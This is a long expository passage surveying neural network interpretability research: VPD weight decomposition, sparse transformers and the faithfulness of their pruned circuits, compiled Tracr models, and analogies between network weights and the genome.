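Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with transcoders or with the important VPD pieces. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did, with all three ways of counting those parts. But VPD had an advantage in this comparison, because they had trained it to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders only to reproduce each layer's output.

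When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD no longer outperformed them in general. The best transcoders raised the loss by only 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD. But these transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Some were trained with the original activations as input to each layer, and they raised the loss by about 3 when they instead received the slightly wrong activations produced by earlier transcoders. VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout. Transcoders trained in sequence had evidently learned to correct one another's errors, which improves the output but is not something the original layers do.

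VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces in this test, whether it had room for half as many pieces as in the main experiment or four times as many. A count that grows with the space available is little guide to how many parts the network has, so the stable count is evidence in VPD's favour.

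The number of pieces is more stable than the pieces themselves. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run, the average similarity was only 0.28, where 1 means identical. Read and write directions scored about 0.5 when compared separately, and single-layer transcoders with their usual training scored 0.81 on the corresponding measure. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be many equally faithful ways to divide the same weights. That is possible, just as programmers can divide a program into functions in more than one way. But then a list of VPD pieces is at best one valid description of the network, and nobody has shown that the different descriptions lead to the same predictions about edits.

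### Closing a bracket

Given the text "< u , v", the four-layer model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. To find the pieces behind this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the decomposition and searched for new importance scores that kept ">" likely with as few pieces as possible. They then drew an attribution graph, in which each node is a piece at a particular token and each line shows how strongly one piece influences another.

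Without an adversary, the search produced a graph of 14 pieces. Its main route is easy to follow. A piece in the third layer's attention picks up the opening bracket, others carry that information to the "v", and pieces in the MLP layers turn it into a prediction of ">". The network predicts ">" correctly when it runs on these 14 pieces alone, but fails completely when an adversary can choose which of the other pieces to leave in.

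With an adversary, the search kept 158 pieces. (A similar graph for the position after "u", where the model gives ">" a probability of 0.119, has 162.) The 158-piece graph includes a stage that the 14-piece account omits, in which the second layer's attention also carries information about the bracket. In the original model, removing that layer's relevant output pieces at the "v" reduces the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. The information also helps the third layer search for an opening bracket, so the two layers work partly in sequence.

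The short explanation is partly right. Its two most influential pieces do cause the model to predict ">", since removing both from the original model lowers that symbol's probability to 0.046, and the model then assigns more probability to other closing symbols. But the remaining pieces also matter, contrary to the explanation.

In a second example, "The princess lost", six pieces alone give "her" a probability of 0.895. This is higher than the original model's 0.586, which is a sign of trouble: the six pieces promote "her" but leave out the parts that favour other words. Under adversarial masks, the probability falls below 0.0005, whereas a graph of 150 pieces keeps it at 0.443. Many earlier studies found circuits by removing everything outside them at once, and Bushnaq and colleagues believe much of this work has the same fault.

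If they are right, accurately explaining how a very small model predicts one closing bracket takes about 150 parts. They labelled many of these but could not interpret one output part, and they did not try to understand the whole princess graph. Graphs for different sentences partly overlap. Of the 150 parts in the princess graph, 95 appear at the same positions in the graph for "The prince lost", so a reader would not have to start again with every prompt.

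### What the graphs leave out

An attribution graph shows how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt, but not the rule for combining them. Nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone, so Bushnaq and colleagues say they have not yet explained the computation. The lines also depend on gradients, so the problem of the saturated attention head arises again.

The missing rules lie largely in the neurons. In an MLP layer, pieces of the first matrix write to the neurons, the neurons apply a nonlinear function, and pieces of the second matrix read the result. If many pieces write to the same neuron, its response depends on all of them together, so understanding the neurons is still necessary after the matrices are split. A preliminary measurement suggests that strong interactions occur mainly within groups of related pieces and with a few pieces that are almost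 always active. The paper calls this measure crude, and it does not measure how much the interactions affect the output.

It is also unclear whether language models have such parts. In toy networks, researchers know the correct mechanisms beforehand and can check that the method recovers them. They have no known mechanisms to check against in a language model, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist there at all. Their method assumes that a network uses different parts on different inputs. Only a small fraction of the pieces matter at each token, which supports this assumption to some extent, but the method's training rewards that sparsity, and the loss rises when only those pieces are kept. A successful edit would be more independent evidence. Bushnaq and colleagues changed a single piece by hand so that the model completed emoticons as surprised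 faces, but they had picked an easy case.

### Tests on other models

Two other groups have tried VPD on larger models and got poor results. Both were proposing their own methods, which they compared with VPD on single matrices instead of whole networks.

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. To test whether a piece has a recognisable meaning, they gave a language model four passages on which the piece was active and one from a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. For VPD's pieces, the language model was right 37% of the time on GPT-2, but only 20% on Gemma and 22% on Qwen. On a similar test in the four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues had found VPD about as interpretable as ordinary transcoders after discarding importance scores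 below 0.1. Cao and colleagues also tried that threshold, but accuracy on the larger models stayed near chance.

They also removed selected pieces from the weights and measured whether the intended feature changed more than others. Removing VPD's pieces was no more selective than removing random ones. With their own method, ASPD, the effect on Qwen was 6.7 times as concentrated as with random pieces.

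Cao and colleagues think VPD struggles because it judges pieces by the model's final output, so the training signal must pass back through every later layer. But when they added a signal from the matrix's own output, VPD's scores rose only to 25% on Gemma and 24% on Qwen, so the signal's long path can explain only a small part of the gap. VPD may also have been insufficiently tuned. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several settings need extensive adjustment for each new model, and they trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 2 billion here.

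ASPD's better scores also come with weaker guarantees. It learns a dictionary of activation features together with the pieces, and uses each feature to switch one piece on or off, so every piece is tied to something people can label. However, Cao and colleagues left out the training terms that make the pieces add up to the original weights and remain removable in any combination, because in their tests these terms had mixed or harmful effects. ASPD's good labels and targeted edits are real achievements, but without those terms they do not rule out the kind of spurious explanation that the lookup table illustrates.

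*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one matrix from GPT-2 small, the original VPD never reproduced the model's behaviour closely enough to be included in the paper's comparison of circuits. The paper's alternative, SWD, approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices made up mostly of zeros. Each resulting piece is still rank-one, but it reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. SWD needs no importance function and can work from the weights alone. It matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of the data, and the paper applies it to single matrices in models of up to 27 billion weights.

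SWD gives up exactness in return. At one of its sparser settings, the product differed from the original GPT-2 matrix by 37% to 42%, relative to the size of the matrix. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, the errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Retraining the remaining nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44, but the pieces were then no longer a division of GPT-2's original weights, so the procedure at that stage is closer to building a more readable network than to reading the original one.

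## The view that networks must be trained to be readable

Analyses of neurons and of parameter subcomponents both try to read networks that nobody designed to be readable. Some researchers accept that such networks may never be fully readable, and would rather build new ones whose weights are understandable from the start. The drawback is that they then understand the new networks rather than the ones people use.

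### A program compiled into weights

In one case, weights certainly are a specification, because someone wrote them. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to a transformer's layers. One kind of operation changes each token's value separately, as an MLP layer does. The other selects tokens for each token and averages their values, as an attention head does.

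One example program computes, at each position in a text, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr converts the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then translates each operation separately into an MLP block or attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts, and arranges these in layers. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others. Finally, Tracr writes out the weight matrices. The finished model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, 12 of which hold the input. An MLP layer sets one of the remaining two to 1 wherever the token is "x". An attention head averages that dimension over the tokens so far and writes the result to the other.

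This model meets all three requirements for a specification. The program describes the model's behaviour on every input it accepts, each variable has its own location in the model, and edits have predictable effects. For example, changing the MLP weights to detect "a" instead of "x" would make the model compute the fraction of "a" tokens. So the transformer architecture does not itself make weights unreadable.

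However, even light training can break the match between program and weights. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to learn a single matrix that compresses their compiled models' residual stream into fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The "x" model worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A model that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction. The compiled version has a separate dimension for each position a number can move to, whereas the compressed one seems to store the position as a single quantity. The two differed even though the training also rewarded the compressed model for matching the original layer by layer.

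Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model. Someone would first have to write the program, and people train language models because nobody could write one by hand. The remaining option is to let gradient descent find the program, but restrict it to weights that people can understand.

### Forcing most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are exactly zero. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others, while one in these networks has only a few dozen connections. With so few connections, the network has little room to spread one concept over many dimensions.

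After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all of them at first, then gradually fewer over the first half of training, ending at about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can return if its update is large enough, because the program still computes updates for it. The models also limit activations to about one in four.

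The design otherwise follows GPT-2, and the training text is Python code written by other language models. The only dense part is a table that scores each possible next token based on the current token. The table is easy to understand, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

### Cutting out a circuit

If a network is readable, a simple task should need only a few of its parts. Gao and colleagues created 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and in another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

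For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do it. Each node had an on/off switch with the same setting for every prompt and token. A node is a neuron, a single channel of an attention head, or a single coordinate that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Gradient descent set the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. A node that was off stayed fixed at its average activation over the training text (mean ablation). The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Its size was the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between its nodes.

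The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the final token is nearly constant, so the head attends to the opening mark, where the key is strong. It copies the value from there, and the value's sign determines which closing mark the model predicts. As in the distance network, a reader can say what every weight in the circuit is for.

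But the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels also have uses outside it. They have 41 edges in total, of which this task uses 9. Only some of the nodes have a single meaning across the whole training text.

Another circuit led to predictions about unfamiliar inputs. To choose between one closing bracket and two at the end of a list, the model must detect whether the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head uses a high average as a sign of nesting. If this reading is correct, a very long nested list should dilute the average, stray opening brackets in a comment should raise it, and both should cause errors. Both did, and the long list also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. These results are better evidence for the reading than the circuit's small size, because the reading revealed mistakes that nobody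 had been looking for.

The bracket circuit was also harder to isolate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left another 59 parts with 1,217 edges out of their account. They doubt that anyone could trace this circuit without starting from examples of the task. Each circuit they interpreted took a researcher about a day.

### Smaller circuits and what they cost

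The sparse model's circuits had, on average across the tasks, about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted text equally well. Ablating only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the full model's performance on the corresponding task, so the model depends on them.

Counting edges favours sparse networks, however, because they have fewer edges everywhere. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from transformers that had already learned to recognise images, retrained what was left, and extracted circuits for 100 kinds of object. These circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as the original network's circuits, but slightly more nodes. Zhang counts nodes because a reader has to interpret them, and by that measure the network's decisions were no simpler. This doesn't refute Gao and colleagues, because Zhang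 removed weights after training, and a much smaller share of them, but it does show that their edge counts could exaggerate the benefit.

Making a network of a given size more readable also makes it less capable. Keeping fewer nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, so a large enough sparse network might be both capable and readable. But Gao and colleagues struggled to preserve readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes this as a challenge.

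Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better training methods could reduce this, for instance by reviving the many neurons that stop responding to anything. The rest of the problem is due to hardware, because AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. A chip designed for sparse networks would still need extra wiring to deliver each weight separately.

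Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the leading models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a forum summary by the paper's lead author, leogao (2025) hopes instead for a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Such a model might contain patterns that researchers could look for in stronger ones. In a comment there, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would work for something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour to be enormous, so people would need AI to help read them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

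### Whether the pruned circuits are real

In February 2026 a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program posted a replication on the forum LessWrong, using sparse models trained on short stories. On two of three language tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication measured circuit size in nodes, so the advantage of sparse training is not just a result of counting edges. The circuits looked interpretable, but many did not match what the full model was doing.

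One task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name, a rule the model had no reason to have learned. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed this rule more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. With so many nodes in the model to choose from, the search can put together a mechanism that the model never uses. Finding a small circuit that does a task is therefore weak evidence that the model does the task that way.

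Some nodes changed their role after pruning removed the rest of the network. One responded positively to male names in the full model, but negatively to female names in the pruned one. Another detected questions only after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended to the earlier name to choose the pronoun. In the pruned model it attended equally to every token, which worked only because the remaining value nodes were nearly inactive on everything except names.

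The pruned circuits also generalised differently from the full model. Another task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him", referring to Leo. The two people in the pruning prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could do well either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The full model can't have relied on the second method, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both people had the same gender. The researcher pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they used only the second method.

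The researcher concluded that these results show a problem with the pruning and leave open whether sparse training is promising. That seems right, since a poor pruning method can miss a simple mechanism that the network contains. The researcher also set unused nodes to zero instead of to their averages, because this gave smaller circuits, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful, although the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues used averages, but they concede that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test, in which the supposedly irrelevant nodes can take any value they have in ordinary text.

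Part of the trouble comes from normalisation, which rescales a transformer's activations to a standard size. When pruning removes most of the signal, normalisation amplifies the rest, so a few nodes can have an effect that would otherwise take many. Holding the scale at the full model's values made the replication's circuits much larger, but improved generalisation in one model and worsened it in another. Zhang also found that pruned networks' circuits look misleadingly small without a limit on this amplification. Adversarial ablation, as in VPD, would be a harder test for an unfaithful circuit to pass. The sixteenfold figure is hard to rely on until someone repeats the comparison with a more faithful search.

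### Describing one weight at a time

Better evidence for sparse training comes from work that does not use pruning. Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim asked whether a single weight can have one description that holds across all the training text. Their standard, quoted by Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, was to write a short piece of code that correctly predicts when the weight matters. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then reported their results in July 2026.

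They set one weight to zero, run the model on a large body of text, and use the KL divergence at each token to find where the predictions change most. A language model looks at these places and writes a predicate, a short Python function that returns true or false for each token based on that token and up to eight tokens on either side. For one weight in OpenAI's sparse model, the predicate is true when the token is "import" or "from".

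To test the predicate, they run the model with the weight present only where the predicate is true, and then with the weight present only where it is false. Two scores compare the resulting losses with the loss of the intact model and the loss without the weight:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only where true − intact loss) / (loss without the weight − intact loss)

inverse = 1 − (loss with the weight only where false − intact loss) / (loss without the weight − intact loss)

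Suppose the intact loss is 2.3400 and removing the weight raises it to 2.3404. If restoring the weight where the predicate is true lowers the loss to 2.3401, recovery is 0.75. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss to 2.3403, the inverse is 0.25. A weight counts as interpretable if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25, so this one just meets both thresholds. The predicate must also be false on at least half of all tokens. A random predicate that is true on 40% of tokens would have a recovery of about 0.4, well below the threshold. The "import" predicate has a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0.

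The language model makes 100 attempts for each weight, and the best one may succeed by fitting chance patterns in the text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore score the best attempt again on ten samples of text that the language model has not seen. Their strictest count, which they call robust, includes a weight only if this score passes and is reliably above what an uninterpretable weight would get.

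| Model | Nonzero weights with a robust description |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on Python | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model | 0.4% |

Other figures from the same project are higher because they use looser measures. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an earlier workshop version, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, based on a single check on unseen text. The abstract of the July paper gives 12 to 31% for sparse models, a range that also counts weights that fail the robust test. The robust rates are the better guide to the difference between sparse and dense models. In the sparse models, 85 to 90% of the variation in scores between weights persisted from one sample of text to another,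 compared with only 47% in Pythia-70m. Much of Pythia-70m's apparent success therefore depended on which text the researchers used.

The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they share a design and training text. The sparse model's rate is about six times the other's. The exact percentages are less certain, since using a different language model to write the predicates changed them by up to about 30 percentage points, but the sparse models always had higher rates.

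Even in the best case, 85% of the nonzero weights have no robust description. Some of them may have a meaning that the predicates cannot express, such as whether a word refers to a person. One weight in the quotation-mark circuit scored −0.98 when the predicate could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could use enough earlier tokens to tell whether a string was open. The 85% figure excludes the zero weights, which need no description and do not affect the network's output. Including them would make nearly the whole network count as interpretable.

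A predicate that passes shows when a weight matters, but not what the weight does then. It can still give more detail than a neuron label. For example, OpenAI's sparse model has a neuron that fires on numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Several of these weights matter for numbers of a particular length, such as one, two or three digits, a distinction the label "digits" would omit.

### Existing models and cheaper kinds of sparsity

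Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse network to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse network together with "bridges", which translate the dense network's activations into the sparse network's and back before every attention and MLP layer. The training rewards accurate translation. It also requires the dense network's predictions to be preserved when a network switches partway through from dense layers to sparse ones, or from sparse to dense.

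To test the bridges, they found the part of the sparse network that represents the type of quotation mark. When a string opened with a double mark, they shifted this part towards its value for a single mark and translated the change into the dense network. The dense network became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These interventions change the dense network's activations on particular inputs, not its weights. The readable weights still belong to a different network, so Bushnaq and colleagues' objection to transcoders also applies here.

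Other researchers have tried restrictions that need less compute. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) further trained existing models of up to 7 billion weights until they used only about 0.4% of their attention connections, without raising the loss. The method works at a far larger scale than that of Gao and colleagues' networks, but it removes connections between tokens and leaves the weight matrices dense.

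*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts activations instead of weights. Each MLP layer of its small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can contribute at any token. A language model described 100 of the neurons and then used the descriptions to predict whether each neuron would fire on new passages. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss, 67% for those in a dense model with equally many neurons, and 50% for guessing. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a single prediction, but Korznikov and colleagues found these small circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, so the doubts about pruning also apply to this result.

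They then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense copy combined about 150 of the original neurons, and its weights reflected the mixture, as superposition predicts. Researchers can also use the copy to test Cammarata's alternative, because they know the original neurons. If recursive generalisation explains mixed neurons, the original neurons combined in one dense neuron should be more closely related in meaning than the same number chosen at random.

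## The view that weights resemble a genome and not a blueprint

Labelling neurons, splitting matrices and training sparse networks all rest on the hope that a network's work divides into parts that people can describe one at a time. Biologists had a similar hope for DNA, but the nearly complete human genome they have had since 2003 has not given them a list matching each gene to a trait. Sloan (2025), in *How the universe stores information*, compares this disappointment to that of AI researchers, who can read every value in their models and still find the result very confusing. The fourth view holds that both disappointments have the same explanation, which is that evolution and gradient descent keep whatever works, whether or not it comes in parts that match what people want to know about.

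### Metaphors for the genome

Biologists have used several metaphors for the genome, and each implies a different way of reading it. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) review these metaphors in *The Genomic Code* and then propose their own.

An architect's blueprint has a line for every wall, so it's clear which line to redraw to move a wall. DNA contains no such drawing of a body. A blueprint also doesn't explain how to build the house, and building is most of what an embryo has to do. Genes fix the result in less detail than a blueprint does, since genetically identical animals differ even when they grow up in nearly identical conditions. The metaphor does suit one step, because the letters of a gene correspond directly to the building blocks of a protein, but the link between proteins and a feature such as the shape of an ear is much less direct.

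In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr and, separately, the geneticists François Jacob and Jacques Monod described the genome as a program. Jacob and Monod had studied how bacteria turn genes on and off. *E. coli* makes its enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present and glucose is absent, much like a conditional statement in code. But Mitchell and Cheney point out that this switch is unusually clear-cut. Most genes turn up or down by degrees, with a good deal of randomness, and an embryo reuses the same regulatory proteins in so many places that nobody can assign them to one tissue. The genome does not contain the explicit, ordered instructions that the word "program" suggests.

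A recipe is less exact than a blueprint. It gives the ingredients and the oven temperature, but the rest depends on chemistry, so no two cakes are quite the same. On this account, the genome can be short because it does not have to specify the physics it relies on, but a reader who does not know that physics will understand little of it.

Developmental systems theory, associated with the philosopher Susan Oyama, goes further and holds that the genome does not direct development at all. On this view, genes are one of several resources a growing organism uses, along with the contents of the egg and the surroundings. In many turtles, for example, nest temperature determines an embryo's sex. If this is right, even a perfect reading of the DNA would not be enough to predict the organism. Mitchell and Cheney find the idea too vague to model. They also give the genome a special role, partly because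 the mother's genome directed the making of the egg's proteins.

Their own proposal is an analogy with the autoencoder, a machine-learning network with a narrow middle. Its first half, the encoder, compresses each training picture, say of a horse, into a few numbers called latent variables, and its second half, the decoder, expands them back into a picture. Once trained, the decoder can produce new pictures of horses. A latent variable need not correspond to a simple trait such as leg length or colour. In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the DNA sequence holds the latent variables, and the developing embryo is the decoder.

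Mitchell and Cheney connect this with a drawing that the biologist Conrad Waddington published in 1957. A ball, representing a cell, rolls down a hilly surface into one of several valleys, which represent types of cell. Underneath, ropes tied to pegs pull the surface into shape. Each peg represents a gene, which pulls at many points on the surface, along with many other genes at each point.

### Many genes and many traits

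Geneticists have separate words for the ways genes and traits don't correspond one to one. A trait is polygenic if many genes affect it. Yengo and colleagues (2022) compared the DNA of 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants associated with height, most of which make a difference of about a millimetre. Together they account for about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, and less among others.

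Pleiotropy is the reverse, where one gene affects several traits. Changing a single letter in a gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, produces the sickle-cell variant. People with two copies have sickle-cell disease, which causes anaemia, attacks of severe pain and damage to many organs. People with one copy are usually healthy and have roughly a 90% lower risk of severe malaria.

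In epistasis, the effect of one gene depends on another. One gene in Labradors determines whether the dark pigment is black or brown, and a second determines whether the coat gets any dark pigment. If two black dogs each carry a hidden brown version and a hidden yellow version, on average 9 of every 16 puppies will be black, 3 brown and 4 yellow. The first gene doesn't affect coat colour in the yellow puppies.

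Breeders regularly change one trait without disturbing others, though these properties would seem to make that impossible. Mitchell and Cheney explain this through combinations of genes. Suppose one gene adds 1 cm to an animal's legs and 1 cm to its tail, while another adds 1 cm to the legs and takes 1 cm off the tail. Neither gene affects only the legs, but an animal with both has legs 2 cm longer and the same tail. An animal with the first gene and a reversed version of the second has the same legs and a tail 2 cm longer. Mitchell and Cheney call this emergent modularity, and note that some image generators allow similar adjustments, such as changing a face's age without changing its expression.

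Two genes can control at most two traits independently, and the calculation fails if their effects do not simply add up, as with the Labradors. Breeders also get results they did not want. For example, chickens bred for rapid growth are prone to leg and heart problems.

Under the genome view, it may still be possible to control separate traits separately, but not through individual genes or, in a network, individual weights. Researchers who look for features as directions in a network's activations already assume something similar, since a direction is a combination of neurons.

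### The argument carried over to networks

Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a mutation spreads if its total effect on survival and reproduction is good, however many traits it alters. Gradient descent similarly adjusts each weight according to its total effect on the loss. If raising a weight lowers the loss on French text by 0.03 and increases it on computer code by 0.01, and the two kinds of text are equally common, training will raise the weight. The weight then affects both French and code, and training will separate the two effects only if doing so lowers the loss further.

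The genetic terms have rough counterparts in the networks described so far. Predicting one closing bracket took about 150 pieces of a small model, which makes that behaviour polygenic. Epistasis corresponds to the nonlinear function. In the distance network, for example, removing neuron 2 matters only when the second input is larger than the first.

In a rough note, *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Olah (2021) likened polysemantic neurons to pleiotropic genes. He suggested only that one might offer lessons about the other, and warned that he might not stand by the note after more thought.

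The pairing is weaker than it looks, because a pleiotropic gene can have a single function. At the molecular level, the sickle-cell variant only makes haemoglobin stick together when oxygen is low, and the anaemia, pain and organ damage all follow from that. In Cammarata's account of neuron 4e:55, a single V-shape detector similarly serves for both cats and cars. So even if a part affects many behaviours, it may still be possible to describe it.

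Olah himself took biology as a reason to look more closely. Biologists who study how genes regulate one another have found small, recurring wiring patterns called motifs, and Olah had found motifs in image networks too. In one motif, a group of neurons repeats the same wiring at different orientations, which can make circuits in the early layers up to 50 times simpler to describe. He added that the biologists' usual methods assume very sparse wiring, which ordinary neural networks lack.

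Some evidence also suggests that optimisation can produce separate parts under the right pressures. According to Mitchell and Cheney, modules tend to evolve when connections are penalised or when the environment's demands vary independently. Gao and colleagues' sparse training limits the number of connections, and their networks ended up with smaller circuits. So the genome view may be correct about ordinary training without holding for everything an optimiser produces.

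### Grown, not crafted

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a more pessimistic conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. It describes AI systems as "grown, not crafted", and Lawfare counts this among the core sources of danger in their account. They set out the reasoning on the book's website. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, they grant that engineers write ordinary, readable code, but point out that this code grows the AI and is not the AI itself. An expert who says that the technology is well understood may mean only this code. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI developers to natural selection, which produces working structures without any understanding of them.

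Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as their standard for real understanding. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they write that its engineers could have stated the entire meaning of every number in it and predicted with some confidence what changing that number would do. They think interpretability researchers are more like biochemists, who can say that a protein may have something to do with Parkinson's disease. They put the field's understanding at less than a thousandth of the Deep Blue level, though they admit they did not calculate this figure.

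Some people who describe networks as grown are less pessimistic about reading them. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, credits Olah with saying that AI systems are grown more than built, and compares this to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Yet Olah has spent years trying to reverse engineer these systems. How a network was made does not determine whether people can read it. Gradient descent also produced the small network that computes absolute values, and its neurons are as tidy as any a person would have designed.

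### What plays the part of the genome

So far this section has compared the weights to a genome, but they could equally be compared to the grown organism, with the training code as the genome.

| In biology | If the weights are the genome | If the training code is the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | Researchers improving their methods |
| Development | Running the network | Training |
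| Environment | The input | The training data |
| Organism | The network's behaviour | The trained weights |

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers understand networks best through the rules by which the networks learn. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. People can understand the code, teach it to students and adapt it to new problems. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains develop and learn.

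They doubt that anyone will find a comparably short description of the finished weights. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, although the game can be played in 255,168 ways, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Most of a network's knowledge comes from the world, which is full of particular facts. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns hold them and that a famous song mentions red ones, and these facts can't be derived from a general principle.

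This is a good argument that a full description must be long, but a long description can still be readable. An encyclopedia is hard to compress, but a reader can look up balloons without reading the other entries, and an editor can correct that entry without changing the rest. To serve as a specification, a network's weights must have contents that can be separated in this way, however long the full description is. Lillicrap and Kording's argument doesn't establish whether they can be.

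*Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), a review, also suggests that shorter descriptions may exist, because in one study up to 95% of a network's weights could be predicted from the other 5%. Lillicrap and Kording would reply that a compressed network is still a network. They accept that an intermediate language may one day exist, and their test for it is whether people could use it to write a capable network directly, without training it. Tracr passes that test for programs that count the letter "x" or sort numbers, but not for anything like object recognition.

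Treating the code as the genome also has a drawback, which the neurobiologist Robin Hiesinger describes for brains on the podcast *BI 124 Peter Robin Hiesinger*. Growing a brain takes far less information than describing the finished one, but nobody can tell from that information what the brain will look like without growing it. The same training program produces a different network when it runs on Python code instead of children's stories, so the code alone cannot specify either network's behaviour. The code, the data, the random starting weights and the order of the examples would together determine the result in principle, but as with a brain, the only known way to find out what that result is would be to train the network.

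### The genomic bottleneck

The laboratory of neuroscientist Anthony Zador has measured how far a short genome can specify a larger network. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) compare the size of genomes with the information needed to list a brain's connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of their connections would take at most about 90,000 bits, which fits easily into its genome of up to 200 million bits. The human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, but listing the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. The human genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain rather than a list of its connections. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (2024), another paper from the laboratory, cites Mitchell and Cheney for the same point, that brain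 development is more than a look-up table.

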